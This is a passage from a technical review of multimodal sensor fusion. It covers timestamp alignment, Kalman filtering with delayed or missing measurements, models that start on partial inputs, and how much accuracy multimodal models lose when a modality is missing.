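A designer who wants an output for every image has to reuse sweeps. The image at 100 ms is nearest to the sweep at 120 ms, which doesn't exist yet. The system must either wait at least 20 ms for it or use the sweep taken at 20 ms, which is 80 ms older than the image.

ROS's approximate-time filter, by contrast, uses each message only once, as *Runtime Verification Containers for Publish/Subscribe Networks* (2024) explains. It may also have to wait before it can determine the best match. If a sweep is stamped 10 ms and the buffer holds an image from 0 ms, the next image might be closer to the sweep. But if the engineer specifies that images are at least 33 ms apart, the next image cannot be closer, so the filter can release the pair immediately. The documentation page *message filters/ApproximateTime* describes this setting, which reduces the delay without changing the output.

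### Correcting for motion

After pairing, software can correct for the car's own movement between the two captures. Let $T(t)$ be the car's pose at time $t$, meaning its position and orientation, written as a transformation from the car's coordinates to those of a fixed map. A LiDAR point $p$ captured at $t_L$ moves to

$$p' = T(t_C)^{-1}\, T(t_L)\, p$$

which is where the point would appear from the car at the image's capture time $t_C$, if it belongs to something stationary. In the example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 0.27 metres in the 13 ms between sweep and image. A road sign 30 metres ahead in the sweep is therefore 29.73 metres ahead in the image, and the correction moves its points accordingly. The car also travels 2 metres during a single 100 ms sweep, so each point needs its own capture time.

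This correction is inaccurate for moving objects. Suppose a van ahead is also travelling at 20 metres per second. Its distance from the car does not change, so its points were already in the right place, and the correction moves them 0.27 metres too close. For an oncoming van at the same speed, the correction accounts for only half of the change in distance. In both cases, the remaining error is the van's own speed multiplied by the time difference, which is minor at 13 ms but reaches 4 metres at 200 ms. To remove this error, the system needs the velocity of each object, which it may not know until it has detected and tracked the object.

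### Waiting, skipping or going ahead

When one sample is late, the system can wait for it, skip the frame or proceed without it. Waiting keeps the inputs aligned, but a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres during a 100 ms wait. Skipping the frame avoids combining misaligned inputs, but the planner has to use its previous result for longer.

A deadline limits how long the system waits for an input. If the deadline is slightly longer than the worst delivery time in normal operation, it will expire only when something has gone wrong. The system can then mark the input as missing, and a model trained with an availability mask can use that signal. A deadline doesn't detect a frozen camera, because the camera still delivers its frames on time. Models that update as each sample arrives avoid the wait.

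### Defining robustness to bad timing

An engineer choosing a tolerance needs to know how much the output can change within it. Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues (2024), in *Sync or Sink?*, gave this question its first formal definitions. Let $f(t_1, \dots, t_n)$ be the output of fusion when sensor $i$ captures its sample at $t_i$, and let $L$ measure the difference between two outputs. Fusion is robust around a reference time $t^\star$ if

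$$L\big(f(t^\star, \dots, t^\star),\, f(t_1, \dots, t_n)\big) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t_1, \dots, t_n \in [t^\star - \Delta,\, t^\star + \Delta]$$

In words, if every sample is within $\Delta$ of the reference time, the output is within $\epsilon$ of what perfectly simultaneous samples would give.

Two other definitions start from the actual capture times and consider every $t^\star$ between the earliest and the latest. Strong robustness requires the output to be within $\epsilon$ of the simultaneous output for every such $t^\star$, while weak robustness requires this for at least one.

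Suppose a car moves at 10 metres per second and a system averages its position from an image at 0 ms and a sweep at 100 ms. The average is exactly where the car was at 50 ms, so the system is weakly robust even with $\epsilon = 0$. But at 0 ms and 100 ms the car was 0.5 metres from that position, so strong robustness requires $\epsilon$ to be at least 0.5 metres.

The 2024 paper applied the definitions to a camera-LiDAR object detector. The detector was moderately robust to misaligned images but especially sensitive to misaligned LiDAR, a pattern that Finkenzeller and colleagues later found in other detectors. One likely reason is that the position of each detected box depends mainly on the LiDAR.

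### Specifying the intended timing

All three definitions compare the output with perfectly simultaneous capture, which is why the earlier two-image system appears to be 50 ms misaligned even when it works perfectly. The alignment sets that Kuhse and colleagues introduced in 2026 extend the earlier midpoint formula to any intended timing. A constraint $C$ states when a sample $s$ should occur relative to a set $R$ of other samples:

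$$C:\; s \sim \Big(\sum_{r \in R} w_r\, r\Big) + \theta, \qquad M_C = t_s - \sum_{r \in R} w_r\, t_r - \theta$$

The weights $w_r$ and the offset $\theta$ describe the design, and $M_C$ is the departure from it. An alignment set is a collection of such constraints. In the experiments, its overall misalignment $M_A$ is the largest absolute value of $M_C$ among its constraints. The system is robust if its error is at most $\epsilon$ whenever $M_A \leq \Delta$.

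For the two-image system, one constraint requires the second image to be taken 100 ms after the first, and another requires the LiDAR sweep to be midway between them. If the images are taken at 0 and 104 ms and the sweep at 60 ms, the departures from these constraints are 4 ms and $60 - 52 = 8$ ms, so the misalignment is the larger of the two, 8 ms. This set of constraints is relative because it ties the samples only to one another. An anchored set ties each sample to a fixed time, here 0, 100 and 50 ms. With the anchored set, the misalignment of the same samples is 10 ms, or 210 ms if they are all taken 200 ms later. An anchored set suits a system whose output must describe a particular moment.

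Kuhse and colleagues tested the idea with a fusion method from Autoware on KITTI, a set of recorded drives from Karlsruhe. One network finds 2D boxes in two images, another finds 3D boxes in the sweep between them, and the system keeps the 3D boxes that match the averaged 2D ones. For each definition and each level of misalignment, they measured the error on 77,500 combinations of capture times. They used these measurements to predict the error with perfect timing and when each sample's timing varied by up to 100 ms. KITTI has a frame only every 100 ms, so the two images were 200 ms apart.

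| Definition of misalignment | Misalignment, perfect timing | Predicted mean position error | Misalignment, ±100 ms variation | Predicted mean position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference time | 100 ms | 0.27 m | 200 ms | 0.36 m |
| Anchored set | 0 ms | 0 m | 100 ms | 0.25 m |
| Relative set | 0 ms | 0 m | 200 ms | 0.35 m |

With the single reference time, the predicted error under ±100 ms variation is about 40% higher than with the anchored set. The relative set does little better, because one sample can be early while another is late, which doubles the apparent misalignment. The detector is the same in every row, so alignment sets improve the prediction without making the system more robust. The errors are measured relative to the detector's own output under perfect timing, so the boxes can still be wrong when the predicted error is 0 metres.

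The results are not a guarantee, because the definition covers every possible combination of capture times and the experiment samples only some of them. For the relative set, the largest error found was 4.8 metres at up to 100 ms of misalignment but 3.9 metres at up to 200 ms. The wider range includes every case in the narrower one, so its true maximum is at least 4.8 metres, and the sampling must have missed worse cases.

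Misalignment is also a weak predictor of the error in any one frame. On an 8.5-minute drive with timing errors of up to 25 ms, even the best-matched alignment sets had a correlation of only about 0.39 with position error, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. The correlation reached 0.81 when a steady clock drift moved all the samples progressively further from their intended times.

### When the timestamp is wrong

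All of these methods rely on timestamps. According to Finkenzeller and colleagues, timestamps can be wrong if a sample suffers a variable delay before it gets one, or if something disturbs the clock. PTP assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If an attacker delays those in one direction by 200 ms, the result of the formula above is off by 100 ms, which is a whole frame at 10 Hz. Encrypting or signing the messages does not prevent this, because the attacker leaves their contents intact. Lengthening an optical fibre can be enough to delay them. Finkenzeller and colleagues recommend using an extension of PTP that protects against such delays and checking whether the sensors agree.

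SyncNet, built by Joon Son Chung and Andrew Zisserman in 2016, is an early example of a check that looks for misalignment in the data itself. It measures how far the sound of a video is out of step with the speaker's lips. One encoder takes five frames of the mouth, and another takes the 0.2 seconds of sound that should accompany them. The two are trained contrastively to tell matching clips from shifted ones. To measure the offset, SyncNet slides the sound along the video and finds the position with the closest match.

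Shahriar and colleagues apply a similar idea to driving in a detector called AION. It maps camera and LiDAR features into a shared space and computes the similarity $S_{ij}$ between image $i$ and sweep $j$. Its training loss is

$$\sum_i (S_{ii} - 1)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \lambda_{ij} \max(0, S_{ij})^2, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{|i-j|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is now a scale for temporal distance. Simultaneous pairs should have a similarity of 1 and other pairs a similarity of 0 or less. Consecutive frames look much alike, so the penalty for confusing them is smaller. With $\tau = 3$, it has a weight of 0.32 for frames one step apart and almost 1 for frames ten steps apart.

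At run time, AION compares a short window of recent images with the corresponding sweeps. Dynamic time warping, an algorithm for matching sequences that run at different speeds, then finds the path with the highest total through the resulting table of similarities. If the streams are aligned, the path follows the diagonal, matching each image to the sweep with the same timestamp. Late images bend the path away from the diagonal and lower the total. The check takes about 3.3 ms.

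Shahriar and colleagues simulated seven kinds of timing fault on KITTI and nuScenes, including freezes, random delays and gradual drift. They report AUROC, the probability that a misaligned window gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the average was 0.95 when the fault affected only the camera or only the LiDAR.

However, an alarm needs a threshold, and AION missed many misaligned windows when the threshold was set so that fewer than 1% of normal windows triggered it. It caught between 25% and 49% of them on nuScenes when one sensor was at fault. On KITTI it caught between 3% and 71%, depending on the fault. AION has more than one chance to catch a fault that lasts for several windows, but false alarms also accumulate. At ten checks a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every ten seconds on average, and in the researchers' design an alarm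 holds back the detector's output.

AION fails when both sensors freeze together, with an AUROC of 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes, far worse than guessing. This is presumably because a frozen image and a frozen sweep from the same moment always match perfectly. A car parked in an empty street produces the same pattern. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding data from the vehicle's motion sensors, which could show that the car is moving while the scene stands still.

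## The case for models that accept inputs as they arrive

Synchronisation makes every output wait for the slowest stream. The delay is short when the sensors share a circuit board, but it can be long when they are separate devices on a wireless network. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaModalX*, measured the effect of waiting in a system that recognises events from sound and video. The video arrives later because its clips are larger. Waiting for the whole clip took 0.486 seconds and gave 83.4% accuracy. Running the same model as soon as the sound was complete, with only part of the video, took 0.149 seconds, but accuracy fell to 58.6%.

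Supporters of this approach argue that distributed systems will never be perfectly synchronous, so a model should use whatever inputs have arrived, account for how old each one is, and revise its output when more come in. Engineers who track aircraft and vehicles have worked this way for decades.

### Predicting through a gap

Their standard tool is the Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It stores an estimate $\hat{x}$ and a variance $P$ that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the quantity grows by a factor $a$ at each step, plus random noise of variance $Q$. The filter first predicts the next value:

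$$\hat{x}^- = a\hat{x}, \qquad P^- = a^2 P + Q$$

It then corrects the prediction with a measurement $y$, whose noise has variance $R$:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad \hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + \gamma K (y - \hat{x}^-), \qquad P = (1 - \gamma K) P^-$$

Here $\gamma$ is 1 if the measurement arrived and 0 if it did not. When $\gamma = 0$, the correction is zero and the prediction is unchanged. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), derive this rule by treating a missing measurement as one with infinitely large noise. Skipping the correction is therefore the optimal response to a gap.

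Take $a = 1$, $Q = 1$ and $R = 2$, with a current estimate of 10 and a variance of 1. Prediction raises the variance to 2. If a measurement of 12 arrives, $K$ is 0.5, so the estimate moves halfway to 11 and the variance returns to 1. If nothing arrives, the estimate stays at 10 and the variance at 2. The next prediction raises the variance to 3 and $K$ to 0.6, so the next measurement automatically gets more weight.

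The filter needs a record of which measurements arrived. Without this record, as Schenato points out in *Optimal estimation in networked control systems subject to random delay* (2008), the filter would treat the zeros in empty buffer slots as real measurements. In the example, a zero would pull the estimate from 10 to 5 and also lower the variance, so the estimate would be worse but appear more certain.

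Prediction can't bridge gaps indefinitely if the system is unstable. When $a$ is larger than 1, each step without a measurement multiplies the error variance by $a^2$. If measurements arrive with probability $\lambda$, the expected variance stays bounded only when $(1-\lambda)a^2 < 1$, which means

$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25 in magnitude, for which the critical rate is 36%. The error grew dramatically when 30% of measurements arrived, but not when 40% did. (For systems with several variables the threshold can be higher, and it may have no simple formula.)

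### Going back for a late measurement

A late measurement describes a past state, so it should correct the estimate for that moment. Schenato's filter keeps recent measurements in a buffer, sorted by timestamp. When a late one arrives, the filter inserts it in order and recomputes every later step.

Suppose the measurement of 12 in the example is late, and the next measurement, 13, arrives on time. The filter's estimate is then 11.8, with a variance of 1.2. When the 12 finally arrives, the filter goes back one step and corrects its earlier estimate from 10 to 11. It then applies the 13 again and gets an estimate of 12, with a variance of 1. It would have reached the same result if both measurements had arrived on time.

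Treating the 12 as a current measurement would give a harmless-looking estimate of 11.875 but a variance of 0.75, when the lowest possible variance is 1 even if all the data arrives on time. The filter would be overconfident and give later measurements too little weight.

With this method, delay is much less dangerous than loss. Schenato proves that, if the buffer is long enough, only the share of measurements that never arrive determines whether the error of his more easily analysed filters stays bounded. One of his examples is an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless balanced. The network loses 25% of the measurements and delays the rest by up to 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds. To keep the error bounded, the buffer must be long enough to catch about 9.5% of the measurements. Only 5% arrive within one step and 10% within two, so a one-step buffer is too short but a two-step buffer is enough.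 Lengthening the buffer makes the estimate more accurate, up to 15 steps.

Recomputing past states takes time, particularly when one sensor is much faster than the others. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) describes a navigation filter that makes a new prediction for every reading from an inertial sensor. A delayed measurement from another sensor usually falls between two of these readings, so the filter interpolates between them to create a state for that moment. It can shorten the recalculation by computing some factors in advance.

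Another option is to correct the current estimate directly with the late measurement. *Update with out-of-sequence measurements in tracking* (Bar-Shalom, 2000) gives an exact formula for this. Predicting forwards is easy because future disturbances are independent of the current state. Working backwards to the time of the measurement is harder because past disturbances helped produce the current state, and the formula has to account for that dependence.

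A sensor with its own processor can avoid much of the problem by sending its latest estimate instead of its raw measurement. Each packet then summarises everything the sensor has measured so far, and the receiver only has to project the newest estimate forward to the present. Schenato proves that this never gives a larger expected squared error than sending raw measurements. However, this method requires all the measurements to come from one place, so it doesn't solve how to combine sensors on different devices.

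All of these filters need equations for how the state changes and how noisy each sensor is. Engineers can write them for a pendulum or a car, but nobody has comparable equations for a speaker's mood.

### Attention across unaligned streams

Neural networks can learn such relationships from data. Before 2019, researchers combining speech, facial expressions and text often aligned the sound and video with the words before training. The cross-attention in the Multimodal Transformer of Tsai and colleagues made this step unnecessary.

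The model has a separate cross-attention network for each direction between two modalities, or six for text, sound and video. Each network repeatedly adds low-level features from a source modality to a target modality. Further networks then process the combined sequences and make the prediction. In Tsai and colleagues' tests on both aligned and unaligned recordings, the model beat earlier methods by a large margin.

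This removed the need to match time steps, but the model still has to wait for the whole utterance because it attends to all of it. Its position codes give each element's place in its own stream, not its capture time, so they would not show that the video is half a second late. Designers would have to supply timestamps separately.

Masking absent items lets attention run on whatever has arrived, and the other weights grow until they again add up to 1. Suppose three video frames have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last frame is missing. The remaining weights become

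$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.3} = 0.625, \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.5 + 0.3} = 0.375$$

If the frames' values are 4, 6 and 5, the output is 4.8 with all three frames and 4.75 with two. The second output doesn't indicate that it is based on less evidence. A Kalman filter's variance would have been higher after a frame was lost, but ordinary attention has no equivalent measure of uncertainty.

The effect is stronger when the best matches are missing. A frame with a weight of 0.02 in complete input gets a weight of 1 if it is the only one left, however poorly it matches the word. The sum of the scores' exponentials falls to 2% of its former value, but the softmax divides by that sum, which removes this evidence of the missing frames. This may contribute to the larger performance losses that cross-attention models can have when a whole modality is missing. One remedy is to pass the availability mask to later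 layers too, so that they can learn to rely less on the attention output when frames are missing.

### Learning the time offset

A model can also use attention to estimate how far two streams are out of step. *DAP-Pose* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this in a network that calculates a vehicle's movement from camera images, satellite positions and an inertial sensor. The images and positions come ten times a second and the inertial readings 100 times a second, so each image has many possible matches among the inertial readings.

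The network slides a window along the inertial data, one reading at a time, and turns each position of the window into a list of features. Each list is a candidate for the movement that the image shows. Cross-attention then uses the image features as the query and the candidates as the keys and values, which produces a summary $F_{\text{out}}$. The network compares this summary with each candidate $F_i$ by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

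$$S_i = \frac{F_{\text{out}} \cdot F_i}{\|F_{\text{out}}\|\,\|F_i\|}$$

In use, the network picks the candidate with the highest similarity, and the position of that candidate gives the time offset. A hard choice like this would block the gradients that training needs, so during training the network takes a weighted average of the candidates instead. Training also uses the correct match $p$, with the loss

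$$\sum_j \max(S_j - S_p + m,\; 0)$$

which is zero only when the correct candidate beats every other by at least the margin $m$. With a margin of 0.3, for example, similarities of 0.9 for the correct candidate and 0.7 for a wrong one still give a loss of 0.1.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on three drives from KITTI, delaying the inertial data by a fixed amount. The table gives the average position error as a percentage of distance travelled and the average orientation error in degrees per 100 metres.

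| Delay | Position error, no alignment | Position error, with alignment | Orientation error, no alignment | Orientation error, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31% | not tested | 0.46° | not tested |
| 0.1 s | 1.81% | 1.39% | 0.75° | 0.53° |
| 0.2 s | 2.55% | 1.37% | 1.05° | 0.55° |

At a delay of 0.2 seconds, the alignment step removed about 95% of the added position error and 85% of the added orientation error, even though the network gets no measurement of the delay.

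The test was fairly easy, though, because each delay was constant, whereas delays on a busy network vary from one sample to the next. Lin and colleagues also omitted the alignment step when they tested synchronised data, so its effect on already aligned streams is unknown. On one drive, the aligned version with delayed data was slightly more accurate than the original with no delay. They attribute such cases to small alignment errors that happened to cancel the model's bias.

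The method can only select from the inertial data in its search window. It can correct the pairing of samples that have arrived, but if the matching sample hasn't arrived yet, the system has to wait or proceed without it.

### Starting on partial data

Two related systems from 2026, AdaFlowLite and AdaModalX, are designed to avoid that wait. They share four authors but start the main model under different conditions.

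*AdaFlowLite* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts processing as soon as part of the data is available and fills in the rest. In the driving tests, the camera images arrive quickly and the LiDAR data slowly, so a small transformer generates the missing LiDAR points from the images and the points received so far.

The system uses only some of the cameras for this. It ranks them by how similar their features are to the LiDAR's and, for sensors whose position is known, by how much their fields of view overlap. It calculates how many to use by multiplying the number of overlapping cameras by the missing share of the LiDAR data and rounding down, with a minimum of one. With four overlapping cameras, it uses three if 75% of the LiDAR data is missing and one if 25% is missing. It gives priority to cameras with dissimilar features, which add new information, if the LiDAR covers the full area around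 the car, and to cameras with similar features if the LiDAR faces forwards.

In a test on recognising drivers' behaviour, where the fast streams were six infrared cameras, accuracy was highest, at 40.8%, when the system chose the input. It was between 35.4% and 39.6% with fixed choices, and 29.9% with all the cameras together.

Liu and colleagues report up to 80.4% lower latency and up to 62.1% higher accuracy, but against different baselines. Both figures come from a test on KITTI with half of the LiDAR data missing. The accuracy gain is over a method that discards the late data. The latency gain is over a method that fills the gaps by searching for nearest neighbours, which took more than twice as long as waiting for the data. Compared with waiting, AdaFlowLite reduced latency by 49.0%.

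Waiting for the complete data was still the most accurate option. On nuScenes, with 25%, 50% and 75% of the LiDAR data missing, AdaFlowLite's accuracy was 4.1%, 3.8% and 4.8% lower than with complete data. Discarding the late data lowered it by 12.7%, 28.1% and 49.8%. Generating the missing data therefore avoids most of the loss, at least on average. But each dataset had only 81 test frames, too few to show how often the generated points hide a real obstacle or create a false one.

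The time saved depends mainly on how much larger the slow stream is than the fast one. AdaFlowLite cut latency by 95.6% compared with waiting when the slow data was 70 times the size of the fast data, but by only 9.4% when the two were nearly the same size. The group's earlier system, AdaFlow, already provided much of this benefit, and was about as accurate and only slightly slower on KITTI. AdaFlowLite's main advance is that it needs half as many parameters.

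### Deciding when enough has arrived

AdaModalX adds a test of whether the available data is sufficient. It works with a large pretrained model on a nearby server that receives data from several phones or cameras.

Each device first runs a small model trained to imitate the large one. This model compares its input with every possible class. If the best match is strong enough, is far enough ahead of the runner-up, or meets a weaker combination of the two conditions, the device answers by itself and the system cancels all remaining uploads. If no device meets any of these conditions, the uploads continue.

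Whenever one modality has fully arrived, a small network on the server computes a score between 0 and 1 for the set of modalities $S$ received so far. The score estimates whether the large model would answer correctly from that set. The server runs the large model if the score reaches a threshold $V_S$, which the designers choose in advance on separate data:

$$V_S = \arg\min_V \text{Latency}_S(V) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Accuracy}_S(V) \geq A_{\text{target}}$$

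Suppose the sound of a clip has arrived with half of the video. If the sound alone scores 0.6, below its threshold of 0.8, the server doesn't run the model yet. It computes features from the partial video, predicts a correction for the missing part and scores the sound and the completed video features together. The server runs the model if that score is high enough and otherwise waits for the rest of the video. The scoring and prediction take about 6 ms.

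Xu and colleagues tested AdaModalX on event detection, driver behaviour, human activities and sentiment, with two large models and several network speeds. It reduced latency by 50.9% on average compared with waiting for every input, and lost less than 2% in accuracy. It was 21.5% more accurate than running on the fastest input alone. The first comparison is more informative, because a system that uses only one input is easy to beat on accuracy.

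The next table separates the contributions of the devices and the server in two of the tasks.

| Version | Events, accuracy | Events, latency | Driver behaviour, accuracy | Driver behaviour, latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for everything | 89.4% | 462 ms | 72.8% | 383 ms |
| Early answers on devices only | 87.9% | 258 ms | 73.4% | 179 ms |
| Early start on server only | 88.7% | 234 ms | 75.3% | 247 ms |
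| Both | 88.7% | 163 ms | 74.0% | 107 ms |

For driver behaviour, every version that sometimes answered early was more accurate than the one that always waited. The large model evidently doesn't always benefit from another input. Xu and colleagues found the same for some sounds. The model they tested recognised a mandolin 71.4% of the time from sound alone and 68.7% with video added.

In a further test on event detection, a selective delay averaging a few hundredths of a second improved accuracy more than predicting missing video features, and combining the two worked best. With early answers on the devices switched off, running the large model as soon as one modality was complete gave 76.0% accuracy in 220 ms. Predicting the missing video features raised accuracy to 83.5%, while waiting selectively without prediction raised it to 86.3%. Doing both gave 88.7% in 244 ms.

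Early answers do cause some errors. In event detection, the devices answered 52.6% of the samples themselves and got about one in twelve of these wrong. The server would have corrected nearly two thirds of those mistakes.

Most of these experiments imitated late arrivals under controlled network conditions. In a smaller trial with real devices, a colour camera and an infrared camera monitored activities in a home. AdaModalX was 52.2% faster than waiting for both inputs and 37.1% more accurate than using the fastest input alone.

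The savings are averages and do not limit the delay in any single case. AdaModalX has no deadline, so if the score never reaches a threshold, the server waits for every input. That may be acceptable in a smart home, but a car's braking system needs a guaranteed response time. Its designers would have to add a deadline and accept a less certain answer when it expires.

Neither system accounts for the age of its inputs. In the event-detection tests, late video still shows the same second as the sound, so it remains useful whenever it arrives. In a moving car, the scene changes while the data is in transit. AdaFlowLite reduces that problem by being faster. In a driving simulator, preparing the data took 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.141 seconds when waiting. At 36 km/h, a car travels 0.4 metres in that time instead of 1.4. But AdaFlowLite has no equivalent of the Kalman filter's prediction step,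 which would carry the result forward to the present.

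## Is accuracy lost because information is gone, or because of what the model learned?

When a camera fails, the system loses the information it provided, and training can't restore it. The system needs another source, such as a second camera, or a way to reconstruct the information if the remaining inputs still contain it in a form the model can't use directly. But if accuracy falls because the model learned to depend on the camera, training it differently or repairing the model's weights can restore accuracy with the same hardware.

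The two gaps defined earlier give an estimate of each part. Let $S(a, b)$ be the score of a model trained on inputs $a$ and tested on inputs $b$, with $T$ for text and $I$ for images. When the images go missing,

$$\underbrace{S(TI,TI) - S(TI,T)}_{\text{missing-modality gap}} = \underbrace{S(TI,TI) - S(T,T)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{S(T,T) - S(TI,T)}_{\text{unimodal gap}}$$

The unimodal gap is the accuracy lost because of what the model learned, while the amount lost because information is gone depends on the task. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) distinguishes redundant information, which several modalities carry, from unique information, which only one carries, and synergistic information, which appears only when modalities are combined. Losing a modality removes its unique information and the synergistic information that depends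 on it, but the redundant information is still available from the other modalities.

### Worse than a model that never had text

*Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2022) tested ViLT, a pretrained transformer that processes image patches and words as one sequence. The paper trained ViLT further on complete image-text pairs, then removed the text from most of the test examples. The scores are F1 for MM-IMDb, accuracy for Food-101, and AUROC for detecting hate speech in Hateful Memes.

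| Dataset | Complete | 30% of text | 10% of text | Image-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb | 55.3 | 31.2 | 23.1 | 35.0 |
| Food-101 | 91.9 | 65.9 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 70.2 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 56.3 |

On the film and food datasets, the model given all the images and some of the text did worse than a model that had never seen any text. Lost information can't explain this, because the first model had everything the second one had and more.

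The Food-101 results can be used to roughly separate the two causes. If the examples that keep their text still score 91.9%, the others must score about 54.8% for overall accuracy to be 65.9%. The result with 10% of the text implies almost the same figure, 54.7%. Removing the text therefore lowers accuracy on the affected examples by about 37 points. About 20 of these points are due to missing information, since the image-only model also falls short by that much, and the other 17 are due to what the model learned.

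Hateful Memes, by contrast, deliberately includes examples that a model cannot reliably classify from the picture or the caption alone, which makes much of the information synergistic. With no text, ViLT scored 54.9, which is 15.3 points below its score on complete input but only 1.4 below the image-only model. Nearly all of the drop therefore comes from lost information.

(The same split isn't possible for missing text on MM-IMDb. Ma and colleagues list a score of 35.0 with no text, which is higher than with 10% or 30% of it and identical to the image-only score, so it may be an error.)

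They then trained the model on three tasks at once: classifying from the image, from the text, and from both. Each task has its own class token, and masks stop the image and text tokens from attending to the other modality. With 30% of the text, accuracy on Food-101 rose from 65.9% to 77.5%. A system that used the original model when text was present and the image-only model otherwise would score $0.3 \times 91.9 + 0.7 \times 71.5 = 77.6\%$, so the training recovered almost all of the accuracy lost because of what the model had learned. On MM-IMDb with 10% of the text, the method scored 37.3 with the masks and 23.0 without them, which is no better than the original model.

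### The best depth for fusion

Ma and colleagues also compared a ViLT that combines images and text from its first layer with one that combines them only in its last layer. With 30% of the text, early fusion was better on Hateful Memes (60.2 against 57.8), late fusion was better on Food-101 (69.1 against 65.9), and the two were nearly equal on MM-IMDb (31.2 against 31.0). They concluded that the best depth for fusion depends on the dataset.

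On Hateful Memes, early fusion lost 10.0 points when text was missing, while late fusion lost 6.7, so early fusion's lead isn't a sign of robustness. It stayed ahead because it had led by 5.7 points on complete input. Early fusion was more accurate there because the task requires combining the picture and the caption.

They found the depth automatically by giving each layer an adjustable score for being the place where fusion starts and tuning the scores on validation data. The search selected early fusion for Hateful Memes and late fusion for MM-IMDb, where the plot summary is usually enough to identify the genre. With 30% of the text, using the search alone lowered the MM-IMDb score from 31.2 to 28.6. It helped only when combined with the three-task training.

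### Twenty-seven comparisons

Sui and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure both parts of the accuracy loss. They tested nine architectures on three datasets. Six join a text encoder and an image encoder by one of three methods (concatenation, gating or cross-attention), with each method tested on both older and stronger encoders. Two combine the outputs of CLIP-style encoders, and the last is BLIP-2, a pretrained vision-language model. The datasets are Hateful Memes, IU-XRay (chest X-rays with radiology reports) and SNLI-VE, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of a photograph.

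The text-only model beat the multimodal model without images in all 27 settings. With both text and images, the multimodal model beat the text-only model in 26 settings and tied it in the other. The table shows the average loss in F1 points, calculated from the models' scores.

| Dataset | Missing-modality gap | Lost information | Unimodal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 2.05 | 0.47 | 1.58 |
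| IU-XRay | 3.07 | 1.61 | 1.46 |
| SNLI-VE | 9.10 | 2.21 | 6.89 |
| All 27 settings | 4.74 | 1.43 | 3.31 |

On average, then, about 70% of the loss came from what the models learned. But this average depends heavily on SNLI-VE, and on Hateful Memes a single cross-attention model accounts for three quarters of the total unimodal gap. Many of the other models there scored between 66 and 69 in every condition. Always answering "yes" scores 66.7 on a test with equal numbers of both answers, so those models may have had little performance to lose.

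The text-only models with older encoders scored about 82 on SNLI-VE without seeing the photographs, because the wording of a sentence often gives away the answer. A multimodal model can check the photograph instead, so it has less need to learn such cues. Part of its unimodal gap on SNLI-VE may therefore come from learning the task properly. Sui and colleagues report that the pattern also appears in datasets without these cues. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, accuracy was 50.8% with text and images, 47.2% for the text-only model and 38.9% for the multimodal model without images. With the wrong images, the multimodal model scored 39.9%, about as low as with none.

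Cross-attention tended to produce larger gaps. With the older encoders, the average gap was 12.0 points for cross-attention, 6.5 for concatenation and 5.8 for gating. But with the stronger encoders, the three averages were between 2.5 and 2.8, and a cross-attention model had the smallest gap of all, 0.08.

All of these results are for missing images. Sui and colleagues tested missing text only on the three cross-attention models with older encoders. For those models, 76% of the accuracy lost when images were missing was due to what the models had learned, whereas 76% of the accuracy lost when text was missing was due to the missing information itself. In these datasets, the text is more useful than the images for predicting the answer. A predictor that uses only the text can therefore do well, and the multimodal models do worse than it when images are missing. When text is missing, the images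 leave much less to predict from.

### Angles between weights

Scores measure how much of the loss comes from what the model learned, but not what changed inside the model. In tests on six tasks with three modalities, Bai and colleagues found that the model's combined internal features moved by an average cosine distance of 0.279 when one modality was missing and 0.456 when two were. But features should move when they contain less information, so this doesn't show that the movement is harmful.

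Sui and colleagues looked at the weights instead. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, which can be written as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the input, $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the layer's response to each, and the columns of $U$ are the resulting output directions. The $k$ directions with the strongest responses span a subspace, which describes the kind of input the layer mainly reads. To compare the multimodal model's subspace with that of a matching text-only model, they computed the principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$:

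$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\big(V_{TI,k}^\top V_{T,k}\big)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. Two planes through the same point in ordinary space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0°. The second is the angle at which the planes meet. If it is 30°, the mean principal angle is 15°.

Across the 27 settings, the mean angle in a layer where text and images interact had a correlation of 0.91 with the missing-modality gap, after the model families were put on a common scale. The model with the largest gap, 20.29 points, had a mean angle of 16° in one cross-attention layer and less than 2° in the final classifier.

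This strong correlation could still have another cause. SNLI-VE has 353,482 training examples, compared with 8,500 for Hateful Memes and 2,928 for IU-XRay. Longer training could turn the weights further and, separately, teach the model to use the images more. Any model that learns a lot from images will also tend to have different weights from one trained without them, whether or not that difference causes the loss of accuracy.

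### Repairing one layer

The better evidence comes from changing the weights. Geodesic Unlearning, the repair that Sui and colleagues propose, turns the input subspace of one layer towards that of the text-only model. It follows a geodesic, the shortest path between the two subspaces, which closes every principal angle by the same fraction $\eta$. The new weights are

$$W' = R + U_k \Sigma_k V(\eta)^\top$$

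where $V(\eta)$ contains the turned directions and $R$ is the part of $W$ outside the top $k$ directions, which stays the same. They used $k = 8$ and $\eta = 0.75$, so a 16° angle shrinks to 4°.

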